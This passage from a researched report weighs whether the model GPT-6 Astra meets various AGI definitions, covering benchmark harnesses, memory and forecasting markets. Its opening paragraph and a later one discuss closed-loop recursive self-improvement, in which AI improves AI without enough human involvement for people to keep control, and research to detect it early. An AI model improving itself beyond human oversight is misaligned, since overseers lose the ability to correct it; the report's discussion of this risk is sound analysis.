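In a September 2026 Substack post, Narayanan argued that regulators should focus on a different trigger, closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without enough human involvement for people to stay in control. He considers this a more important and practical target than superintelligence, the amount of computing power used, or a given level of harm. He also quoted a new OpenAI statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. But there is still no agreed way to measure this threshold, and he warned that handing tasks to AI is a long way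 from automating the whole research process.

### Whether progress in 2026 weakens the argument

Opinions about AI agents changed quickly at the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." The leap on ARC-AGI-3 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within a year.

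Rapid gains in ability don't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan, because their claim is about AI's effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that anyone who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their view. Software is a better test, because companies have adopted agents fastest there. Narayanan wrote in his September post that people had expected output to explode and programmers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. He said many teams had since reached that point but still needed programmers and were releasing software only moderately faster. It was unclear, he added, whether users were better off.

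This supports the idea that even heavy use of AI need not cause a sudden change in output. It fits less well with the idea that adoption takes decades, because many teams handed over most of their coding in about a year. Software may be unusual, since programmers already work on computers and can run automatic tests on what an agent writes. A hospital or a court has to change much more before it can rely on an agent. We won't know for many years whether Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the economy as a whole.

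They have kept to the main argument since Astra's predecessors appeared, with an explicit exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference lecture, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. He also said that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he again predicted that AI's effects would unfold over decades, and he rejected the label of AI sceptic.

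On 10 November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three expect AI to keep improving quickly and think that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change", but they still believe that people and organisations will set the pace. One of their projects will look for early signs of recursive self-improvement by giving agents open-ended research to do, since expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced in a first trial.

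According to a comment in the forum thread *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also once said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The account is second-hand, but the test is reasonable, and Astra's low score on AutomationBench suggests that Astra doesn't pass it.

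## How the definition decides the answer

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. Under OpenAI's Charter, the question is open because OpenAI has not published the data on paid work needed to answer it. Astra reaches the lowest of Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, but so did ChatGPT in 2023. A score based on psychological tests would probably place Astra below AGI because of its memory. ARC Prize's definition has the most direct evidence, but the result depends on the harness.

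### The Charter and the value of work

To check whether Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as the Charter requires, an investigator would have to do four things:

1. List the tasks that people are paid to do and put a value on each, such as the wages employers pay for it.
2. Measure how well the people who do each task perform it.
3. Give Astra the same tasks and let it finish them without anyone steering it.
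4. Add up the value of the tasks at which Astra did better, and see whether it comes to more than half of the total.

The Charter doesn't specify whether to measure work by number of jobs or by wages, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose a town has 60 clerks who earn £25,000 a year and 40 surgeons who earn £100,000. A system that outperformed every clerk but no surgeon would beat people at 60% of the work measured by jobs, but only 27% measured by wages.

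OpenAI's definition also doesn't say whether physical work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed levels of AGI in *Position*, note that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, and take this as a sign that the company didn't mean to include physical work. That is a reasonable guess, but including physical work would make a large difference, since a language model can't lay bricks or change a hospital bed. METR avoids the problem by limiting its definition to non-physical work.

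The investigator would also have to decide which humans Astra must outperform. Morris and colleagues think the Charter best matches the second-highest of their five levels, at which a system does at least as well as 99% of skilled adults. Someone else could read the same sentence as requiring only that a system outperform the average worker. An AI accountant might meet the lower standard years before the higher one.

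OpenAI has published nothing close to this for Astra. According to an October 2026 article by the news site EconoTimes, the company didn't even report a result on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Artificial Analysis ran its own version, and Astra ranked below Sol's earlier position. Even a first-place result could not have settled the matter, because the benchmark samples tasks from 44 occupations. The sample would have to represent most paid work, and somebody would have to weight the tasks by value.

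The Charter's other condition, autonomy, needs separate evidence. Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows, suggests that it would struggle to meet this condition. Astra has not been tested against the Charter's full definition, but on present evidence it would probably not meet it.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on two dimensions instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. Level 0 means no AI, and the table gives the other five levels for general systems.

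| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | None |
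| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | None |

The word "skilled" makes these levels harder to reach than they might seem, because a system is compared only with people who can do the task. To be Competent at translating Portuguese, for example, it has to match or beat at least half of the people who know Portuguese. Beating the average adult in Britain isn't enough, since that person can't translate a sentence of it.

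A general system must also reach the level on most non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It can far exceed its level on some tasks. Astra's best results in mathematics wouldn't raise its overall level if it remained below the median skilled adult on most other tasks.

Morris and colleagues deliberately left out a benchmark, because they thought choosing the tasks would take people from many organisations and disciplines. They expected a system would have to pass a very high percentage of the tasks, though probably not all, since people aren't consistent across every task either. Testers would keep adding new tasks, because nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do. Showing that a system has not reached a level is much easier, because testers only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the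 system can't.

Astra is at least an Emerging AGI, since it is far more capable than the 2023 models that Morris and colleagues put in that category. Brockman could therefore cite this framework and be right that AGI is here, but he could have said the same of ChatGPT three years earlier. The Competent level matters more because Morris and colleagues consider it the closest match for many older definitions of AGI. Astra may well be above the median skilled adult in mathematics and programming. But the AGI Society found no direct results for Astra on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence, so there is no good basis for judging whether it does as well on most cognitive tasks.

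Google DeepMind has since tried to make such a judgement possible. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes comparing a system with people on each. It concluded in March 2026 that existing benchmarks were not good enough for this, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It also proposed replacing the earlier comparison group, skilled adults, with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. On legal questions, the 2023 framework would compare Astra with people who know the law, while the 2026 one would compare it mostly with people who don't. The same answers could therefore put Astra below the median under the 2023 framework and above it under the 2026 one.

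### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues keep autonomy apart from ability. Their second scale, also numbered from 0 to 5, describes how a person and an AI system share the work. A traveller who needs a flight can illustrate it:

- **Level 0, no AI:** she finds and books the flight herself.
- **Level 1, tool:** she stays in control and uses AI for small parts of the job, such as translating a foreign airline's website.
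- **Level 2, consultant:** she asks a model to compare the fares, then decides.
- **Level 3, collaborator:** she and the model work out the trip together.
- **Level 4, expert:** the model leads, and she gives feedback or handles a few steps.
- **Level 5, agent:** the model does everything on its own.

Morris and colleagues use "agent" for a system at autonomy level 5. This is narrower than the meaning in most discussions of AI, where a model that stops for approval before every payment is still called an agent. They assume that a level 5 system acts as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. They expect this to become workable only with Exceptional AGI or above, although a system that is unusually strong at one kind of task might be given more autonomy for that kind of task.

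Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still have to decide how much to allow. They may reasonably allow less than a system could handle, for instance where a mistake would be dangerous or where a student needs the practice. They can also allow more than a system has been shown to handle. A traveller who lets Astra search, choose and pay unattended has given it the highest degree of autonomy, though nobody has shown that it is even a Competent AGI. Knowing Astra's level would help her decide how much autonomy to give it.

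The framework takes reliability into account only indirectly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the language models of 2023 were already AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if a model can write code or do mathematics "but is not reliably correct". Errors therefore lower a system's performance rating, but the framework doesn't set a maximum error rate or require testers to repeat a task.

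A rating can also overstate how well a system performs for most users. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They added that it might be only Competent in ordinary use, since most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images.

### Ten abilities and one score

Unlike the other definitions, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a single number for how far a system is from AGI. Each of ten abilities is worth 10%, and a system counts as AGI only if it scores 100%, which represents a well-educated adult.

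According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with 16 broad human abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, leaving ten. The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
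|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind while using it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it has recently learned | 0% | 0% |
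| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures are out of date, and several of the gaps have probably narrowed. Most of the reasoning marks GPT-5 lost were for induction, or working out a rule from examples, and Astra's performance on unfamiliar puzzles suggests that it would do better. But GPT-5's score can't be used as Astra's. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the scores from the 2025 paper.

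Adding the ten scores together can hide a serious weakness. A system that was perfect in nine abilities but had no long-term memory storage would score (9 × 10%) + 0% = 90%, which sounds close to AGI. Such an assistant could discuss a client's divorce with great skill on Monday and not remember on Tuesday who the client was. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example, compare the condition to amnesia, and advise publishing all ten scores rather than the total alone.

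Multiplying the ten scores together, or taking the lowest as the overall result, would avoid the problem by giving the forgetful assistant a zero. Either rule would arguably suit the paper's view of intelligence better than a sum, because the paper compares a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. It weights the ten scores equally to reward breadth and concedes that other weightings could be reasonable. Using a sum doesn't change which systems qualify as AGI, since 90% still falls short of 100%, but it does change how close a system seems to be.

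*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a related criticism. The psychological theory is fixed, so a company can't rewrite it to suit a new model, but whoever applies it to a machine still has to choose how to weight and combine the abilities and how to test memory. It is also unclear whether a system passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it. Autonomy is not among the ten abilities, so a system could in principle score 100% under this definition and fail the Charter's.

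The conditions for testing memory could decide Astra's result. In one of the paper's sample questions, a model has to repeat the grocery list from an earlier conversation. If a harness had saved the list in a file and showed it to Astra, Astra would answer correctly. One examiner might give full marks for that, while another might object that Astra had read the list rather than remembered it. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the second view. They use the term "capability contortions" for techniques that cover up one weakness with another strength, including very long context windows and searching for stored documents. They argue that these workarounds don't replace a memory that builds up over days or weeks.

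On that view Astra would almost certainly fall short, since Forrester found that it lost what it had learned in a game when the run ended. Even with a lenient examiner, it would need full marks everywhere else to qualify, including for not making things up. Astra has not been tested against the definition, but it probably does not meet it.

Avoiding hallucination is worth only 4 of the 100 points, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. A system that constantly invented facts but was otherwise perfect would score 96%, even though that fault could make a legal or medical assistant unusable. The tests of memory storage also cover one other aspect of reliability, whether a system keeps applying a user's preferences without being reminded. This might matter more than skill at calculus for a booking agent told never to buy extras.

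### ARC Prize's definition and its games

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on its newest benchmark, describes how the foundation tries to measure part of this ability with 135 small computer games that no player has seen before.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys or an undo button and, in some games, click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying actions and watching what changes. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little use. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

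The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people typically need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it gets 25% for the level, and if it needs 100 it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions penalises a system that tries everything until something works. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only moves in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, and a system that beats the human figure on a level earns a small bonus that can make up for a weaker level in the same game. A system with a total of 62.7% may therefore have finished more than 62.7% of the games, but with wasted moves.

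The human figure comes from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public at a San Francisco test centre. About ten people tried each game once, without training. ARC Prize first compared AI systems with the second-best player, but later switched to the median because a lucky early choice could give one player an unbeatable result. The change was in place by April 2026, well before Astra.

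A system that matches the human baseline on every level has done better than a typical person would. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game meets that standard if at least two people finished it. In the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (about 42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another. People also had a time limit of about 20 to 30 minutes per game. The median covers only the players who completed a level, so those who gave up don't lower the standard.

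When the foundation released the benchmark in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, a result that Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called both scandalously good and scandalously bad. Less than two months later, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### What the two harnesses test

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model sees everything it needs to solve the game, but it carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to write. If it writes down a move but not the plan behind it, it has to work out the plan again on the next turn.

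The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage Astra's memory. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserved Astra's earlier work. Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter at the "none" setting than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. This suggests that the gap came mostly from what Astra could retain between moves rather than from how much it reasoned about each one.

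OpenAI's score for Astra changed from 98.6% in the draft announcement to 99.9% on the public page, probably because OpenAI switched to the better of two results. Both are real results in the table, obtained with the Provider Adapter, the first at maximum effort and the second at the "high" setting. Picking the best of six runs makes a model look better, though in this case the worst was only about three points lower.

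The much-quoted finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels comes from the run that scored 98.6%. Once Astra had worked out the rules, it tended to play about as efficiently as a person, or better. The foundation had expected AI systems to still need more exploration than people even once they could solve the games, which was wrong for Astra.

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, states the case against the higher figure. At the benchmark's launch, the foundation had already refused to report official scores for models with a harness, because a developer could build the solution into the software. It had seen this with a harness from researchers at Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to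 any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argued that a true AGI shouldn't need people to prepare it for a particular task.

According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter manages memory in a general way and contains no strategies for the games. The people in the study also remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, so it is hard to call memory an unfair advantage. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, because that is what people use. The paper acknowledges the odd consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

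Constantin's headline goes too far, because the harness let Astra use its own reasoning and didn't supply the answers. But quoting 99.9% without naming the harness would be just as misleading. The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with another company's model, since every model gets the same interface. The 99.9% figure is a better guide to what Astra can do with OpenAI's own memory features. A business that connects Astra to its own software might get a result closer to either figure.

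Forrester's evidence that Astra builds its own tools comes from another harness, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. It wrote small programs to navigate the maze, plan fights and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats this as the joint performance of a model and its tools. The human players couldn't run code, so these results aren't directly comparable with theirs.

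### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

With the Provider Adapter, Astra matched or beat people on ARC Prize's own measure of efficient learning. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI because of how it defines AGI.

The definition covers any skill a human can acquire, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 test very few such skills. They are closed puzzles, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. They don't test the kind of learning a new shop assistant has to do, from customers who contradict themselves and a manager who changes the rota. The foundation had also warned at the launch, before it saw Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

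The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra hasn't done. Anyone who accepts that condition can conclude from the games alone that Astra falls short of AGI, but someone who thinks the Provider Adapter is a fair test needs evidence from outside the games.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reached a similar conclusion on the day of the launch. He was impressed, and felt vindicated, because Astra's notes described the games in a compact code of objects, positions and rules, and he had argued for years that AI needed explicit models of this kind. But he said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His view carries some extra weight because he also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a much broader test.

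The games may also have been less new to Astra than they were to people. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a company could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them, and its authors believe something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. They deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes the problem less likely, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about Astra's training for outsiders to rule it out.

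"As efficiently as a human" is open to interpretation too. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which roughly measure how much experience a player needs. It doesn't count money or energy. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game attempted and another $5 for each one solved, so people were still around 20 times as efficient by cost. Counting actions fits Chollet's idea of intelligence better, but an employer deciding whether to replace a worker would care about the cost.

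The foundation plans harder benchmarks, perhaps including tests of open-ended innovation. It describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and humans, so it will replace each benchmark once AI systems have mastered it. The definition of AGI has stayed the same, and each benchmark was only ever meant to test part of it, although defenders of Astra could say the foundation raises the standard whenever AI meets it. The drawback is that passing an ARC-AGI benchmark can't establish that a system is AGI, though failing one can count against it.

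### The verdicts side by side

The definition of AGI that Marcus proposed in 2022, quoted by Morris and colleagues, explicitly requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". None of the definitions in the table is as explicit about reliability, and none limits how often a system may fail when it repeats a task.

ARC Prize's definition is the furthest from doing so. Its games come without instructions, so they can't show whether an agent keeps to the instructions it is given. A wrong move usually loses only a few points and can often be undone, but an agent that buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can't reverse the purchase. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* warns that a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task, and says that anyone who deploys a system should also test it on the actual job, whatever its cognitive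 profile.

| Definition | Threshold | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | Is reliability required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous; outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Scores on samples of office and computer tasks, but no measure of most paid work | Untested | Not explicitly, though "highly autonomous" may imply it |
| Levels of AGI, at the Competent level | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Strong in mathematics and coding; no agreed set of tasks | Untested (the lower Emerging level is met) | Partly: errors lower the rating, but there is no maximum error rate |
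| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten equally weighted abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025; Astra didn't retain what it learned in a game after the run | Untested, but probably unmet | Partly: avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 points in 100 |
| ARC Prize | Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | On ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter | Unmet if the Standard harness is the fair test; otherwise untested beyond the games | No |

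## How forecasting questions decide whether AGI has arrived

Nobody can score a forecast about AGI until someone has written down what would count as AGI. Forecasting sites do this with resolution criteria, which replace the disputed word with observable events and specify who will judge whether they have happened. The two best-known AGI questions are on Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Neither is known to have resolved by 4 December 2026.

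Suppose two friends disagree about when AI will be as good as a travel agent. They could agree to give a model 100 unfamiliar booking requests, have a retired travel agent mark the results, and count the answer as "yes" if the model gets at least 95 right by the end of 2028. This gives them a bet they can settle, but it only tests how well the model handles those requests. If the model gets 96 right but can't calm an angry customer, the friend who bet "no" has to pay, but can still fairly say that AI isn't as good as a travel agent.

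### Metaculus's weakly general AI question

The easier of the two questions opened on Metaculus in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It is now about "weakly general AI". The original text included a caveat that AGI is difficult to define precisely, and listed four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

| Test | What the system must do | Evidence so far |
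|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for typed conversation | Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time in 2025, but not under the prize's rules |
| Common sense | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Language models have passed 90% on one such set, Winogrande |
| School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Well within current ability, but a condition about training data is unverified |
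| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No known attempt by a current general model under these rules |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "The vase wouldn't fit in the box because it was too small", "it" has to be the box.

The mathematics test is hard to settle because the question requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Past exams are all over the internet and OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained Astra, so outsiders can't check whether it meets this condition. A company could train a new model without the exams, but it has little reason to spend the money. The test itself should be easy for AI systems, which have won gold medals at academic olympiads.

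Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests it could do well at the Atari game, since both require a player to learn from the screen. But the Atari game also requires well-timed jumps, while ARC-AGI-3 set no limit on how long Astra could think between moves. The rules allow the "equivalent" of 100 hours, which might let a tester pause the game while the model thinks.

A single system has to pass all four tests, so GPT-4.5's result in conversation can't be combined with Astra's results in games. Metaculus wanted the system to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress while playing a game.

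The question can be resolved if someone demonstrates a system that passes these four tests, or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would. OpenAI could therefore try to settle the matter with a short announcement about the tests. Brockman's remark that AGI was here doesn't count, because he didn't claim that Astra could pass them. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

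The median date forecast on Metaculus slipped by 16 months in less than a year, although models improved quickly. It was April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and 17 October 2027 two months later, according to a copy of the page *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). By late July 2026, it was August 2028. Forecasters may have come to doubt that anyone would run the tests, or decided that the remaining ones were harder than they had thought. The July forecast predates Astra.

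### Metaculus's general AI question

Metaculus opened a more demanding question in August 2020. It has four tests, which only have to be possible for some humans. A copy of the question on the play-money market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, describes one as a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges are told to ask interesting and difficult questions. The other three tests cover robotics, knowledge and programming.

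| Test | What the system must do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass the two-hour test | No known pass; GPT-4.5's conversations lasted only about five minutes |
| Robotics | Assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from instructions written for people | No known demonstration by a system that meets the other criteria |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | The best models reach the average; the minimum in every subject is harder to confirm |
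| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but no known result for Astra |

The robotics test probably explains much of the gap between the two questions. A system could outperform people at every office job and still fail because it couldn't build a toy car. But one successful assembly is enough to pass, even if later attempts fail, so the test measures capability more than reliability.

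The median date for this question has barely moved. In August 2025 it was July 2032, and that October it was June 2033. A copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032, and in late July 2026 the median was October 2032.

Some forecasters think even these criteria are too easy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the author worries that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself might pass. Traders gave a 76% chance that the criteria would prove too weak, but only about seven people traded, so the figure means little. The market resolves according to whether its author feels comfortable calling the system that passes AGI, which brings back the disagreement that Metaculus's criteria were supposed to remove.

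Metaculus was still showing forecasts for both questions in July, which is good evidence that they were open then, but there is little evidence for the period since. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small site that grades public predictions, didn't include the weakly general AI forecast among its settled ones on 4 September, but that was only a day after Astra's launch. The weaker question resolves to the day on which the successful system and its capabilities were first publicly described, so the official date could be earlier than the demonstration that settles the question.

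### What the experts were asked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It set a very high standard for AGI, requiring a system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among a separate group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

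The experts' answers suggest that AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that probability falls by 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

The word "every" also makes the forecast date later. A system that surpassed nine in ten lawyers, accountants and programmers, but only half of all therapists, wouldn't qualify. Forecasters are therefore predicting when AI will have met the standard in the last remaining occupation and people will have recognised that it has.

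AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish AI research, reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. Its surveys have defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers answered in December 2024, before the coding agents of late 2025 changed many people's expectations, so the result is a poor guide to what they would say now.

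The leaders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. Hassabis has predicted it for 2028 or 2029, and Shane Legg reportedly sees a 65% chance of it by 2028. Legg has used "minimal AGI" to mean an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can, a far lower standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | When given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Probably "minimal AGI" | 65% chance by 2028 | Reported in 2026 |
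| Hassabis | AI without today's gaps in learning, memory, reasoning and consistency | 2028 or 2029 | 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes the four easier tests | Median of August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system that passes the four harder tests | Median of October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 50% chance by 2042 | December 2024 |
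| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | April and May 2026 |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The two Metaculus questions give a rough measure of how much the definition of AGI affects forecasts, because both appeared on the same site on the same day. On the October 2025 page, the median date for the harder criteria was about five years and eight months later than the median for the easier ones. Most of that gap probably comes from the criteria, although the two groups of forecasters weren't identical.

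The uncertainty about progress was larger. For the harder question alone, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045, nearly 17 years. Everyone was answering the same question, so most of that range comes from what forecasters expect of AI, including how soon anyone will run the tests, rather than from different definitions.

Definitions alone also don't explain the difference between the two expert surveys' dates. AI Impacts' definition is stricter in some respects, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. On that basis, its date should be later than the Forecasting Research Institute's, but it is at least eight years earlier. Either the two surveys must have reached people with different expectations, or how the question was asked affected the answers.

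Definitions matter more when Legg's forecast is compared with that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Someone could consistently expect a system to match typical human abilities by 2028 but not to beat top professionals in every office job until 2050. That person would have to expect slow progress from typical to expert ability, though. Anyone who thinks AI will soon speed up its own development would expect the two dates to be close together.

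People also change their forecasts without announcing a new definition. In March 2026, The Hans India's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* reported that Hassabis expected meaningful progress on AGI in five to eight years (2031 to 2034), and only with major breakthroughs. The dates he gave afterwards are at least two years earlier. "Meaningful progress" is vague, so the newspaper may have been summarising his answer to a slightly different question.

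Another survey asked about the method of reaching AGI, which is a separate question from the date. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* reports that 76% of researchers questioned by an AI association in March 2025 thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. A researcher could hold that view and still expect AGI by 2030 if she thought someone would soon find a better approach. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to treat 2050 with caution.

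### Markets on an announcement

Some forecasting questions don't need a definition of AGI because they depend only on whether a company announces it. Polymarket, where people bet real money, has run one about OpenAI. A "yes" share pays $1 if the announcement happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of roughly 12%.

According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, "yes" bets on the 2025 version of the question win if the company, or "an official representative" speaking for it, says publicly that it has built AGI. The main evidence is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" can also be used. As no announcement came, the price of a "yes" share fell to a tenth of a cent.

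The version for 2026 appears to use the same rule. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* recorded a price of 12 cents in early June. It says Polymarket settles the question through a system called UMA, where an approved user proposes an answer that stands unless someone challenges it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote. ClearMarket notes that the rule has no tie-break for sources that disagree.

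Brockman's remarks in September were hard to judge under this rule because he is an official representative of OpenAI, but he gave a personal opinion and avoided a formal declaration. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Brockman posted a few days later that the AGI era was beginning, whether people credited Astra, its predecessor or its successor. He didn't announce in that post that OpenAI had created AGI either.

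The clause about credible reporting gave "yes" traders a better argument. Constantin put "Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived" in a headline. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI had made no formal claim, so there was no consensus that it had announced AGI.

Polymarket apparently didn't treat the remarks as an announcement. Its market seems to have been still open on 7 September, four days after the launch, because the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) mentioned what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. There is no known "yes" resolution since then, and the deadline is 31 December.

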